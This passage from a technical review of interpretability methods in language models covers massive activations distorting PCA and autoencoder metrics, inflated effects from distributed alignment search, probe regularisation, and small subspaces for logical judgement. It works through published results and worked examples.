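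Delisle and Tan also left out the first position and refitted PC1. In a separate experiment, they removed PC1 while the model ran. The table gives the effect of removal on perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to the actual next token. A perplexity of 50 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. Delisle and Tan report the logarithm of these figures.

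| Model | PC1's share, all tokens | PC1's share, first position left out | Perplexity, unchanged | PC1 removed | PC1 set to its average for the position | PC2 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97% | 4% | 51 | 113 | 51 | 68 |
| Pythia-160M | 92% | 88% | 53 | 67 | 58 | 54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 3% | 13 | 100 | 13 | 16 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 13 | 4,640 | 85 | 13 |

"Removed" means that every token's PC1 coordinate is replaced with the same overall average. In Llama-3.1-8B, this multiplies perplexity by more than seven, but using a separate average for each position does no harm, so the model depends on a particular constant on the first token. In Qwen-2.5-7B, averaging by position repairs only part of the damage, presumably because some of its massive activations occur at positions that vary with the text. That would also explain why leaving out the first position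 hardly changes PC1's share of the variance.

Excluding the first position can fail even for Llama. Its tokeniser normally puts a special marker at the start, and when Delisle and Tan turned this off, PC1 still held 91% of the variance with the first position excluded. Filtering by vector length seems more reliable. In Qwen3-8B-Base, discarding the 0.8% of tokens whose vectors were more than five times the median length reduced PC1's share of the variance at layer 18 from 99.1% to 2.5%.

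To see what PC1 contains, Delisle and Tan trained probes to recognise sentiment, news topics and emotions. With the full activations, average accuracy over four datasets was between 79% and 86%, depending on the model. Removing PC1 changed average accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. With PC1 alone, it was 38% to 40%, compared with about 35% for random guessing. So a component can be necessary for the model to work and explain nearly all the variance while holding almost no information about the subject of the text.

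### How a good score can hide a large error

Delisle and Tan were mainly interested in sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild each activation from a small selection of learned directions called features. Researchers often judge them by how much variance the rebuilt activations explain. Let w be PC1's share of the variance, E₁ the fraction of the variance along PC1 that the autoencoder fails to explain, and E₂ the fraction it fails to explain in all the other directions together. Since PC1 is at right angles to the rest, the errors add up:

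total unexplained fraction = wE₁ + (1 − w)E₂.

A single dominant direction is easy to rebuild, so E₁ is close to zero. Dropping that term gives

E₂ ≈ total unexplained fraction × 1/(1 − w).

In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1's share of the variance, w, was 0.99888 on the test texts, so the factor 1/(1 − w) is about 890. The autoencoder left only 0.037% of the total variance unexplained, but multiplied by 890, that is 33% of the variance outside PC1. The same arithmetic applies to any method judged by explained variance, and Bouwens's figures for document models would also need a check for massive activations.

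The damage from removing a feature can also mislead us about whether the feature is meaningful. An autoencoder can rebuild PC1 from two features that each point partly along it and partly sideways, with the sideways parts canceling out. If both features are at 60° to PC1, rebuilding a value of 1,000 takes 1,000 units of each. Deleting one feature leaves 500 along PC1 and an error of 866 sideways. The model may then perform much worse, even though the deleted feature had no meaning of its own.

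This seems to be common in practice. Delisle and Tan ranked an autoencoder's features by how much removing them hurt performance, and retrained the autoencoder from a different random start. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 features had no close match in the retrained autoencoder, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. When they removed PC1 from the autoencoder's input and added it back afterwards, the share of top features with a match rose from 5.5% to 73%. A direction may therefore have a large effect on performance without reflecting something stable in the model.

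### Keeping 95% of the variance and losing the model

In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026), of the company fraQtl AI Research, tested whether high-variance directions are sufficient by keeping only the leading principal components of GPT-2's activations in blocks 3 to 8 and measuring perplexity on held-out text.

| Directions kept, of 768 | Variance kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
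| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| All | 100% | 47 |

Eight directions hold about 95% of the variance, but keeping only those raises perplexity from 47 to 3,441. Even the last 0.1% of the variance makes a large difference.

Salfati describes a direction's importance as its variance times its sensitivity, which is how strongly the model's output responds to a change of a given size along that direction. If, as a simple approximation, moving an activation a distance x along a direction with sensitivity s raises the loss by sx², then replacing a coordinate of variance σ² with its mean raises the loss by sσ² on average. PCA ranks directions by σ² regardless of s, so it would rank a direction with a variance of 1,000 and a sensitivity of 0.001 above an equally important one with a variance of 1 and a sensitivity of 1.

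The formula is useful, but Salfati's measurements don't support the conclusion drawn from it. Salfati reports that sensitivity is roughly the same in all 768 directions and infers that importance is spread broadly. But if sensitivity were uniform, importance would be proportional to variance, and the eight leading directions would hold about 95% of the importance. The measurement also used random noise of only 1% of each activation's length, which may be a poor guide to the effect of deleting a coordinate entirely.

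Massive activations offer a better explanation. Most of GPT-2's variance comes from the first token, whose activation is nearly constant, so the eight directions may mostly describe that token and capture little of the other tokens' content. Delisle and Tan's figures fit this. At layer 6 of GPT-2, PC1 and the next 64 components explain about 98% of the total variance, but those 64 components leave 54% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

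### What this means for difference vectors

Studies that apply PCA to differences between matched inputs avoid much of this problem. A token can attend only to earlier tokens, so if the first token comes before the image, its activation is the same for a photograph and its edited copy. Subtracting the two activations then cancels the massive activation exactly. A massive activation on a later token cancels only if it occurs on the same token, with nearly the same value, in both runs.

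Images make this less certain. *Mind the Spike* (Ngnawé, Pequignot et al., 2026) looked for massive activations on image tokens in 25 vision-language models and found them in ten. In an example from Qwen3-VL-8B, one appears on a text token at block 6 and another on a patch of sky at block 16. Common image corruptions often create massive activations or move them to another patch. In nine of the ten models, deliberately chosen changes of at most 1/255 of the pixel range could create or remove one, while yes/no answers stayed the same in 93% to 100% of attempts.

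Painting over part of a photograph could therefore leave a massive activation in one run and not in the other. The difference vector would then contain an entry in the thousands, and a few such pairs could determine PC1. A control that paints over unrelated regions, like the one for the text-reading component, offers some protection because it should disturb massive activations too.

Projection raises a separate concern because it acts on the whole activation. Suppose a token's activation consists almost entirely of a massive value M along one coordinate, and the direction being removed is a unit vector with component c along that coordinate. Projection reduces the massive value to M(1 − c²) and adds an error of size Mc√(1 − c²) in the other coordinates. With c = 0.1, the massive value falls by only 1%, but the error is about 10% of M. With c = 0.7, the massive value falls by about half.

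Disturbing massive activations on image tokens may do little harm. When Ngnawé and colleagues prevented or greatly reduced them, the outputs of eight of the ten models stayed nearly the same. The first token is the greater worry, given what happened when Sun, Chen and colleagues set its values to zero. Difference vectors also contain no information about the first token, since its difference is zero. A researcher who projects out a direction at every token therefore applies the projection to the first token too, even though it played no part in finding the direction.

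Three checks would show whether massive activations are responsible for a result:

- **Leave out the affected positions.** The researcher would exclude the first token, and any other token with an unusually long vector, from both the PCA and the projection. If the capability still disappears, damage to those tokens can't be the reason.
- **Measure the overlap with PC1 of the raw activations.** A dot product near zero at the same layer would make the problem unlikely where massive activations dominate that component. The formula above gives a rough idea of the damage if the overlap is larger.
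- **Remove an unrelated component of equal size.** The coordinates have to match in size on the first token as well as on the others, which usually rules out PC2 when PC1 holds nearly all the variance.

In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) suspected that image tokens become attention sinks when their keys, the vectors that attention heads use to decide where to attend, point the same way as the key of the text's own sink. When they gave that key to eight random image tokens, those tokens drew 91% to 97% of the attention within the image. A random key of the same length drew at most 9%, so the effect came from the key's direction and not from the size of the change.

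Steinberg and Gal report none of the three checks for their text directions. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the losses on spatial and counting questions are small, so a destroyed massive activation is an unlikely explanation, but a smaller disturbance remains possible.

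## Patching a single direction: effects larger than those of the whole state

Copying an activation's coordinate along one direction from another run often changes a model's output more than copying the whole activation. CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 language tasks such as matching a verb to its subject, measures how strongly each method can push a model towards the answer for a different sentence. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) point out in *Whose Effect Is It?* that one trained direction typically scores two to three times as high on this benchmark as the whole activation. Effect size therefore can't measure how much of a capability a direction carries, because the whole activation contains everything that lies along each of its directions.

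### How distributed alignment search trains a direction

The trained directions come from distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. The researcher starts with a hypothesis about a variable that the model computes. For example, when a sentence begins "When Mary and John went to the store" and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", GPT-2 usually continues with "Mary". It might do this by keeping track of whether the repeated name came first or second. To look for this variable along a single direction v, DAS takes four steps:

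1. Run the model on a base sentence and on a source sentence in which the two names have swapped places, and store the activations h_b and h_s at one layer and token.
2. Replace the base activation's coordinate along v with the source's: h′ = h_b + (h_s·v − h_b·v)v.
3. Continue the base run from h′ and compare the answer with the one the hypothesis predicts, which here is "John".
4. Adjust v by gradient descent to make the predicted answer more probable, keeping the model's own weights fixed, and repeat with many pairs.

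To patch several dimensions at once, DAS trains a rotation of the whole activation, swaps the first few rotated coordinates and rotates back. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes this as patching in a transformed basis. The usual score is interchange accuracy, the share of pairs for which the patched model gives the predicted answer.

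DAS can find structure that a search over neurons misses. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to detect when two pairs both contain equal objects or both contain unequal objects. With 16 neurons per layer, DAS reached 100% interchange accuracy for the hypothesis that the network first compares the objects within each pair, while a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 60%.

They also applied DAS to networks with random weights. DAS failed on small networks, but interchange accuracy rose above chance when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. With enough dimensions to search, DAS can find a direction that changes the answer even though the network does not use that direction for the task.

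### A direction built from two parts that do nothing alone

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how this can happen in a trained model. Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x to its output. It stores x as the activation (x, 0, x) and computes

output = 0 × (first entry) + 2 × (second entry) + 1 × (third entry).

The first entry varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second would affect the output if it varied, but it is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. Only the third entry carries information from the input to the output.

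Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which ignores the third entry, adds (2, 2, 0) to the base activation. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had copied the source input. This happens because the patch adds half of the difference in the first entry between the two runs to the second entry, which affects the output.

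Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 Small, in the hidden layer of an MLP that earlier work had found unimportant for the task with the two names. The hidden layer has 3,072 dimensions and the MLP's output has only 768, so at least 2,304 of the hidden layer's dimensions cannot affect the rest of the model. The table gives the fall in the model's preference for the right name, measured in log-odds, as a percentage of the original preference. At 100% the model has no preference on average, and a negative value means the patch strengthened the preference for the right name.

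| What the patch copied | Fall in preference | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Copying the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the preference, the opposite of the intended effect, while copying one direction removed almost half of it. Most of that reduction disappeared when the part of the direction that has no influence by itself was removed, as the small example would predict. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the patch opened a pathway that the model does not normally use. They recommend searching in the residual stream instead, since every update to a token passes through it.

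Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these effects as facts about how networks spread information over many entries. They also argue that a direction that changes only 4.2% of answers, in a model that gets 91.6% right, is the result of a failed search. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argue that several components often contribute to the same answer, and that three with an effect of this size would be enough to change it. The low rate makes the direction a less impressive discovery, but it does not explain why copying the whole layer had the opposite effect.

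Makelov and colleagues also reported such directions for factual recall, such as making a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues' objection is stronger here because each direction came from a single pair of facts. A search with thousands of adjustable numbers and one example can easily find a direction that produces the required answer but would work for no other fact.

Wu and colleagues' main technical argument concerns the test in the table's third row. They show that the sensible direction in the small network, (0, 0, 1), also fails this test. Removing the part that cannot affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, which is 20% of the way to 5. But this result depends on leaving the vector shorter than length 1. Makelov and colleagues rescale it, and patching along (0, 2, 1)/√5 gives an output of 5. Rescaling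 therefore removes the drop here, although Wu and colleagues write that it would make the drop larger. The misleading direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, leaves the same vector after removal and rescaling, so it passes too. With or without rescaling, the test can't distinguish the sensible direction from the misleading one in this network. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions instead of one.

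The two sides overlap. Geiger, who helped develop DAS and write the reply, is also an author of the conference version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

### The effects of the parts add up

Tanyel and Ayvaz offer a simpler way to think about these cases. Let Δ = h_s − h_b be the change in the activation, and let w be the gradient of the output score, which lists how much the score rises per unit of each entry. If the score responds in proportion to the change, then

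effect of copying the whole activation = w·Δ,
effect of copying only the direction d = (w·d)(Δ·d).

Summed over a full set of perpendicular directions, the second expression equals the first. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the remaining directions together have a negative effect. This holds for any such set of directions, but only to first order, ignoring curvature in the network's response.

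With w = (2, −1) and Δ = (1, 1), copying the first entry changes the score by 2 × 1 = 2, and copying the second changes it by −1 × 1 = −1. Copying both changes it by 1. Copying only the first entry has twice the effect of copying the whole activation because it leaves out the second entry, which lowers the score.

The largest effect that patching a single direction can have is ½(w·Δ + |w||Δ|), which is 2.08 in this example. The direction halfway between w and Δ produces this effect, and the direction perpendicular to it has an effect of −1.08. The same formula covers the case Makelov and colleagues describe. If w = (0, 1) and Δ = (1, 0), copying the whole activation has no effect, but copying along (1, 1)/√2 changes the score by ½ and copying along (1, −1)/√2 changes it by −½.

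One could also describe this activation as holding two pathways that cancel. Makelov and colleagues think this is less likely for the MLP in GPT-2, partly because they could still find such directions after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. We can't use additivity to choose between the two descriptions, but we can use it to calculate the net effect that the network itself passes on, which is zero in the example with w = (0, 1).

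### Changing only the training objective

DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the desired answer becomes more probable, so it favours directions whose effect exceeds that of patching the whole activation. To test whether cross-entropy caused these larger effects, Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective and kept the same starting directions. They used 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters.

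They began with the last activation before the output, where copying the whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. In 1,124 cases, patching some single direction could clearly have a larger effect. DAS trained with cross-entropy exceeded the whole-input effect in 1,096 of them. Its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large, depending on the model. They then trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, with a squared penalty for overshooting or undershooting. The median result was 3.0% away from that target.

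In the middle of the network, one position usually carries only part of the total effect, so the reference should be the effect of copying the whole activation at that position. Across six small models, DAS trained with cross-entropy significantly exceeded this reference at 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of task, layer and position. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the reference, its effects stayed close to the reference, so the excess comes largely from the training objective. The patched model does change its answer by that much, but this shows what an edit can make the network do, which may be more than the network normally does through that position.

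They recommend a three-step check for any learned direction. First, the researcher copies the whole activation at the same place, both alone and together with one other part of the sentence, and takes the larger effect as the reference. Second, the researcher reports the direction's effect as a multiple of that reference and does not count any excess as stronger evidence. Third, if neither copy has an effect but patching the direction does, the researcher should not conclude that the network uses that place. They also advise repeating the patch at each place with all later attention weights held at their values from the base run.

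In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B judges a film review that contains the word "cherished". Patching the trained direction at that word in layer 10 produces 0.86 of the effect of replacing the review's key words with negative ones. Patching the whole state there produces only 0.10, so the ratio is about 8.5. With attention held fixed, the direction's effect falls to 0.09, so the patch evidently works mainly by making later heads attend more to the word.

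The check measures the size of an effect and can't establish whether a direction is the right one. Patching the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 also produces an effect 14% larger than its reference, although Makelov and colleagues have good independent evidence for that direction. Its cosine similarity with the direction that most affects the name-copying heads is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 expected for random directions.

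### Probes that predict well and change nothing

A probe can have the opposite problem, predicting a property accurately while its direction has almost no effect on the model. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, trace this to how ordinary least squares sets a probe's weights. Along each principal component of the activations, the weight is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n),

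where n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. With λ = 0, a small accidental covariance can produce an enormous weight if the variance is small enough. If two components have the same chance correlation with the target but one varies 100 times less, the probe gives that one 100 times the weight.

They trained probes to predict the birth years of 8,000 people from the activations of Llama-2-7B, then copied the coordinate along each probe's direction from one person's activations to another's. The unregularised probe fit its training data best, but patching along its direction left the error in the model's answer at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. Patching along a regularised probe's direction reduced the error to 7.1, and patching along the DAS direction reduced it to 6.4. The regularised direction was 26° from the DAS direction,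 and the unregularised one was 85° from it.

Testing the probe on new people would have exposed the problem here, because the unregularised probe did worse on them than the regularised one. The same kind of test would have missed the problem in a small transformer that Emneby and colleagues also studied, where the unregularised probe was about ten times more accurate on held-out data but had virtually no effect on the output. They recommend choosing λ by the effect of intervening, and they did this for the regularised probes above, which gives those probes some advantage in the comparison.

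High variance doesn't identify the useful direction. In Llama-2-7B, the top principal component had about 6,700 times the variance of the best regularised direction, which had little weight on that component. Massive activations could explain the top component's high variance. At the sizes reported for this model, they would need to occur on only about 30 of the 8,000 names, perhaps names ending in a full stop, such as "Jr.".

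### What carries over to principal components

PCA doesn't use the model's output to choose directions, so it doesn't select for inflated effects. In the published CausalGym scores, PCA's direction had a median effect 0.41 to 0.56 times that of the whole activation, depending on model size, compared with 2.1 to 3.1 times for DAS. Tanyel and Ayvaz corrected an error in the benchmark's code that affected 19 tasks, and PCA still scored low on most of them. CausalGym applies PCA to ordinary activations, so applying it to the differences between matched pairs might work better. If every pair differs along the same direction, copying PC1 of those differences copies the whole difference and has exactly the same effect as copying the whole activation.

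A researcher can bring the incentive back by trying many layers and component counts and reporting the most damaging combination. This search is much weaker than training thousands of numbers by gradient descent, but it favours large effects for the same reason.

In the small copying network, removing a direction has the same problem as patching it. Projecting out (1, 1, 0)/√2 from the activation (5, 0, 5) leaves (2.5, −2.5, 5), and the output falls from 5 to 0. The direction looks completely necessary, although the network uses only the third entry.

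PCA would not choose this direction, because the second entry never varies. More generally, a direction's squared weight in PC1 can't exceed the ratio of its variance to PC1's, so a nearly dormant direction with 1% of PC1's variance has a weight of at most 0.1. This bound protects the leading components fairly well against the mixture that Makelov and colleagues describe, at least on inputs like those used for the PCA.

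Additivity does carry over, because it holds for any perpendicular directions. To first order, removing a component v from an activation h changes the output score by −(w·v)(h·v), and removing several perpendicular components changes it by the sum of these terms. If h has coordinates (1, 1) along two components and w is again (2, −1), removing the first lowers the score by 2, while removing both lowers it by only 1.

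This might explain why removing three components across layers 16 to 20 of Qwen3-VL-4B lowered reading accuracy by 76.3 percentage points, less than the 86.1 points lost by removing PC1 alone. The second and third components could contain something that makes the right answer less likely once PC1 is removed. Nobody has tested this. Tanyel and Ayvaz studied copying, not removal, and a first-order formula may be very inaccurate for large changes at five consecutive layers. A direct test would remove the second and third components at those layers and leave PC1 in place. If the explanation is right, the log-odds of the correct answer should rise.

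## Logical reasoning: testing whether a small subspace is enough

Most of the experiments described so far removed or patched directions. Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, instead tested whether a few directions are enough for judging simple logical arguments. They kept only 2 of the 4,096 dimensions at one layer of Qwen3-8B, and 1 of the 3,840 at one layer of Gemma-4-12B. Both models still judged nearly all the arguments correctly, and removing those dimensions instead reduced their accuracy to chance. Together, these results are much stronger evidence of a small pathway than removal alone, but the pathway may carry only the model's final judgment of an argument, not the reasoning that led to it.

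### How the search works

Each question gives a rule, a fact and a conclusion. The model has to answer 1 if the conclusion follows and 2 if it doesn't. For the rule "If the desk is cool, then it is pink", there are four basic forms:

| Fact | Conclusion | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| The desk is cool | It is pink | Yes |
| The desk is not cool | It is not pink | No |
| The desk is pink | It is cool | No |
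| The desk is not pink | It is not cool | Yes |

The answer depends on whether the fact concerns the "if" part or the "then" part and whether it affirms or denies that part, and knowing only one of these does not help.

Kean and Boix-Adsera first computed μ, a layer's average activation on unrelated text. They then replaced the activation h of every token at that layer with

h′ = μ + UUᵀ(h − μ),

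where the columns of U are k perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. This keeps an activation's coordinates within the subspace and sets everything else to its average. The later layers then run as usual. To remove the subspace instead, they set only the coordinates within it to their averages.

They found U by gradient descent, adjusting it until the model's next-token probabilities matched those of the unmodified model as closely as possible, which doesn't require the correct answers. They repeated the search for different values of k at 15 layers in each model, looking for the smallest subspace that preserved accuracy. The search can miss smaller subspaces, so the k it finds is an upper bound.

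### What the models can still do

The table shows the results at layer 22 of Qwen and layer 21 of Gemma, averaged over the two models.

| Task | Only the subspace kept | Subspace removed |
|---|---|---|
| Logic, three test sets (normally 99%, 97% and 97%) | 99%, 96%, 96% | 51%, 50%, 51% |
| Factual questions, word recall, ignoring a distracting word, multiplication | At or below chance | Almost unchanged |
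| Predicting the next words of an article | Severely disturbed | Almost unchanged |
| PrOntoQA (deduction about invented categories) | Impaired | Impaired |

Scores can fall below chance because any reply other than the permitted answers counts as wrong.

The search required only that keeping the subspace preserve logic, so it is a real finding that removing the subspace destroys logic and spares other tasks. However, Kean and Boix-Adsera highlighted these two layers after examining many, and other layers are less selective. At the last layer they tested in Qwen, removing the subspace reduced accuracy on two-choice factual questions to 0% when the answers were labelled 1 and 2, but had no effect when the labels were A and B. By that layer, the subspace evidently controls which digit the model writes.

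### Why a subspace can pass one test and fail the other

Suppose a model has to output +1 for a valid argument and −1 for an invalid one, and its activation has two entries.

- **Two copies of the answer.** Both entries contain the answer y, and later layers take the sign of their sum. Keeping only the first entry gives (y, 0), and removing it gives (0, y). The output is right both times, so the first entry is sufficient but not necessary.
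- **Two parts of the answer.** The first entry, a, is +1 if the fact concerns the "if" part and −1 if it concerns the "then" part. The second, b, is +1 if the fact affirms that part and −1 if it denies it. Later layers multiply them, and ab is +1 for exactly the two valid forms. The product is 0 if a is missing, and also 0 if only a remains, so the first entry is necessary but not sufficient.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang et al., 2025) calls these arrangements OR gates and AND gates, and finds that OR gates typically connect backup paths for the same function.

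Removal experiments can be misleading when a model holds copies of the same information in other directions. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) removed the direction that a probe used to read a quantity, such as how deeply a series of brackets was nested, and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case tested. Jiang then removed direction after direction until no linear probe could do better than chance. Removing all of these directions reduced the accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89% in relative terms, compared with under 3% for random subspaces of the same size.

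The logic subspace passes both tests. At these layers, it appears to be both necessary and sufficient for the models to answer this kind of question.

### Reasoning, or only its result?

Much of the reasoning may be finished by layer 22. Kean and Boix-Adsera also trained probes to tell valid arguments from invalid ones, and these became nearly perfect by layer 21 in Qwen. A yes-or-no verdict fits into a single number, so it is not surprising that two dimensions are enough once the model has computed it. The earlier layers could use all 4,096 dimensions for that computation. Kean and Boix-Adsera found that logic generally needs a larger subspace in earlier layers, which would make sense if the model were condensing an argument into a verdict.

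In Gemma, a single dimension was enough at layer 21, but the probes became nearly perfect only at layer 24. One dimension still provides a number for every token, so different tokens could carry different parts of the argument. In plots of a two-dimensional subspace, Gemma's activations clustered by argument form, whereas Qwen's separated by validity. Some of Gemma's reasoning may therefore have happened after layer 21.

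The subspace must also carry information about the answer format. The projection acts on the instruction's tokens too, so the one or two numbers that remain for each token must be enough to make the model answer "1" or "2" rather than something else. Removing the subspace at these layers does not disturb other tasks that use the same labels, so the model doesn't generally need it to output the two digits. But every logic question used 1 for valid and 2 for invalid. Swapping the labels, or asking for the words "valid" and "invalid", would show whether the subspace depends on this convention.

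The subspace could also represent a broader judgement that something is correct. In PrOntoQA, the model judges whether a statement is true, and removing the subspace hurts its performance. In most of the control tasks, the model instead chooses between two options or calculates a number. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, found that judgements of validity and truth overlap in other Qwen models. They computed one direction from arguments that a model judged valid or invalid, and another from statements that it judged true or false. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.48 to 0.64, and adding either direction in some late layers could reverse the other judgement. To test this explanation, one could remove the subspace from Kean and Boix-Adsera's models and ask them whether simple factual statements are true.

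The factual questions are a poor test of whether the subspace matters for other kinds of logic, because only three of their 59 sources concern logic. Qwen normally answers about 80% of the two-choice questions correctly, so falling to chance on those three sources would lower its average by only about 1.5 percentage points.

### What other subspaces of the same size achieve

Kean and Boix-Adsera optimised the subspace for the task. In Qwen, they could adjust 8,192 numbers, two for each of the 4,096 dimensions. They trained the subspace to match the model's normal output, so the training did not reward the inflated effects seen with some trained directions. But a trained subspace can still pass both tests even if the network does not use it.

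In the small copying network from the previous section, for example, removing the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 reduced the output from 5 to 0, although the network normally relies on the third entry alone. If the average activation is zero, keeping only that direction turns (5, 0, 5) into (2.5, 2.5, 0), and the output, twice the second entry plus the third, is still 5. The direction therefore looks both necessary and sufficient. Many other directions in this network also pass both tests, so one useful check would be to repeat the search from different starting points and measure how closely the resulting subspaces agree.

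Kean and Boix-Adsera don't report how well the models do with other subspaces of the same size, whether random or made of principal components. Other studies show how informative such controls can be:

- **Keeping directions.** *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) reports that a small transformer kept 99.8% accuracy with about 13 of the 128 leading directions of one weight matrix. Random subspaces of the same size gave 12.5%, and chance was 1.0%.
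- **Changing principal components.** Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, gave models a few example word pairs, such as countries and capitals, and a new word to complete. They selected three principal components along which the answers were most predictable from the questions. Changing an activation along these altered the answer in 96% to 100% of trials in three models. An equally large change along the three least predictable components altered it in 1% to 25%. In Gemma 3, the contrast nearly vanished for products and companies, at 9% against 6%.

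A random two-dimensional subspace would be as weak a control here as a random direction is for text reading, because the model would almost certainly fail with so little of the activation left. Training a two-dimensional subspace for word recall or factual questions at layer 22 would be a more informative control. If the model could also do those tasks with only the trained subspace kept, the small size would be a property of two-choice questions in general, not of logic specifically.

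Massive activations would also complicate a comparison with principal components. From layer 6 onwards in Qwen3-8B, a single coordinate accounts for 99.98% of the variance. The successful subspaces in later layers overlap with it no more than chance would predict, so they probably contain well under 1% of the variance, and PC1 would be nearly useless for finding them. The same coordinate also disrupted the search at layer 6, which stalled with the model close to guessing. The search succeeded when Kean and Boix-Adsera forced the subspace to include two fixed coordinates, so a failed search doesn't prove that no small subspace exists.

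### Does the logic subspace transfer?

Kean and Boix-Adsera trained the subspace on 11 kinds of wording and tested it on three others, including rules about one set being a subset of another. They also tested it on arguments made from invented words. Accuracy stayed at about 96% when only the subspace was kept, so the result doesn't depend on particular words or on whether a conclusion sounds plausible. But the test questions share the training set's instruction, answer labels and four argument forms, so the result shows transfer to new wording rather than to an independent dataset.

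PrOntoQA is closer to being an independent dataset, and the subspace transfers to it only partially. Removing the subspace hurts deduction on PrOntoQA, but keeping only the subspace doesn't preserve it. Deduction over several steps presumably needs information that a single conditional argument doesn't.

### A fixed subspace with changing contents

A subspace can work across many datasets without its directions having fixed meanings. In *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?*, de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026) gave the vision-language model Ministral 3 (3B) nine labelled images from three classes and a tenth to classify. The labels were invented words such as "Rud" and "Baz", so the model had to compare the images. The images came from ten datasets, including flowers, aircraft, textures and satellite photographs. The model classified 82.4% correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

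At each layer, de Senneville and colleagues took the activation at the token just before each label and trained a linear map from its 3,072 dimensions to 128. They trained the map to make dot products large between images of the same class and small between images of different classes. At layer 16, assigning the tenth image to the most similar class in this smaller space was about 90% accurate. The same method applied to the full activations did little better than chance. They estimate that only about 10 of the 128 dimensions matter, and the leading 10 account for 91% of the variance after the map.

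Like a probing result, this shows that the information is present in about ten dimensions. The test of sufficiency differs from the one for logic because an external classifier used the subspace, and the rest of the model was never run on the subspace alone.

When de Senneville and colleagues removed the 15 leading dimensions, accuracy fell by 12.9 percentage points, compared with 1.9 points when they removed a random 128-dimensional subspace. Doubling the activation's coordinates in the 15 dimensions raised accuracy by 3.9 points, so the model clearly uses them. But removing them eliminated only about a quarter of the model's advantage over guessing, so the model must have other ways to compare images, even though the researchers call the subspace necessary.

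They also suggest why so few dimensions are enough. To classify by similarity, a model needs only the dot products between the images in the prompt. Ten images span at most ten dimensions, so the model can project them onto their own principal components without changing the dot products. The components differ from prompt to prompt, but the model can write the resulting coordinates into the same subspace every time.

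For example, the aircraft images in one prompt might differ mainly in wing shape, and the flower images in another mainly in petal colour. The model could represent wing shape in the first prompt and petal colour in the second along the same direction v. We then could not interpret a coordinate of 0.9 along v without knowing which other images were in the prompt.

De Senneville and colleagues prove that a simplified form of attention can perform this compression. When they blocked attention between images in the 2% of Ministral's heads that best fit the theory, the usual gain in accuracy from ten dimensions disappeared. They acknowledge that they haven't found the exact theoretical mechanism in the model. A direct test would be to place the same photograph among different sets of images and measure how its coordinates change.

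They also tested transfer between datasets by training one map on image tokens from textures only and another on image tokens from aircraft only. In layers 7 to 15, each map became increasingly accurate on the other dataset and on all ten combined, but the map trained on a given dataset still worked better on that dataset. The subspace is therefore partly shared and partly specific to the kind of image. The map they had trained on the tokens before the labels, using images from all ten datasets, also helped separate positive from negative film reviews, which contain no images.

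The effect of removing the subspace also depends on the task. Removing all 128 dimensions lowered accuracy by 4 to 17 points on three other classification tasks, but raised it by 3.0 to 6.5 points on three of four tasks that asked whether two things matched. De Senneville and colleagues suggest that similarity to the earlier examples is misleading in matching tasks, because the answer depends only on the new pair. With about 200 questions per task, the smaller changes could be due to chance.

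If they are right, transfer can mean that datasets share a subspace the model uses for comparisons, even if the information it encodes there differs between datasets. The text-reading directions could transfer from road signs to infographics for a similar reason. Removing them would disrupt reading in both, but the coordinates along them wouldn't necessarily represent the same property of the text in each.

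## Truthfulness: when a direction learned on one kind of statement works on another

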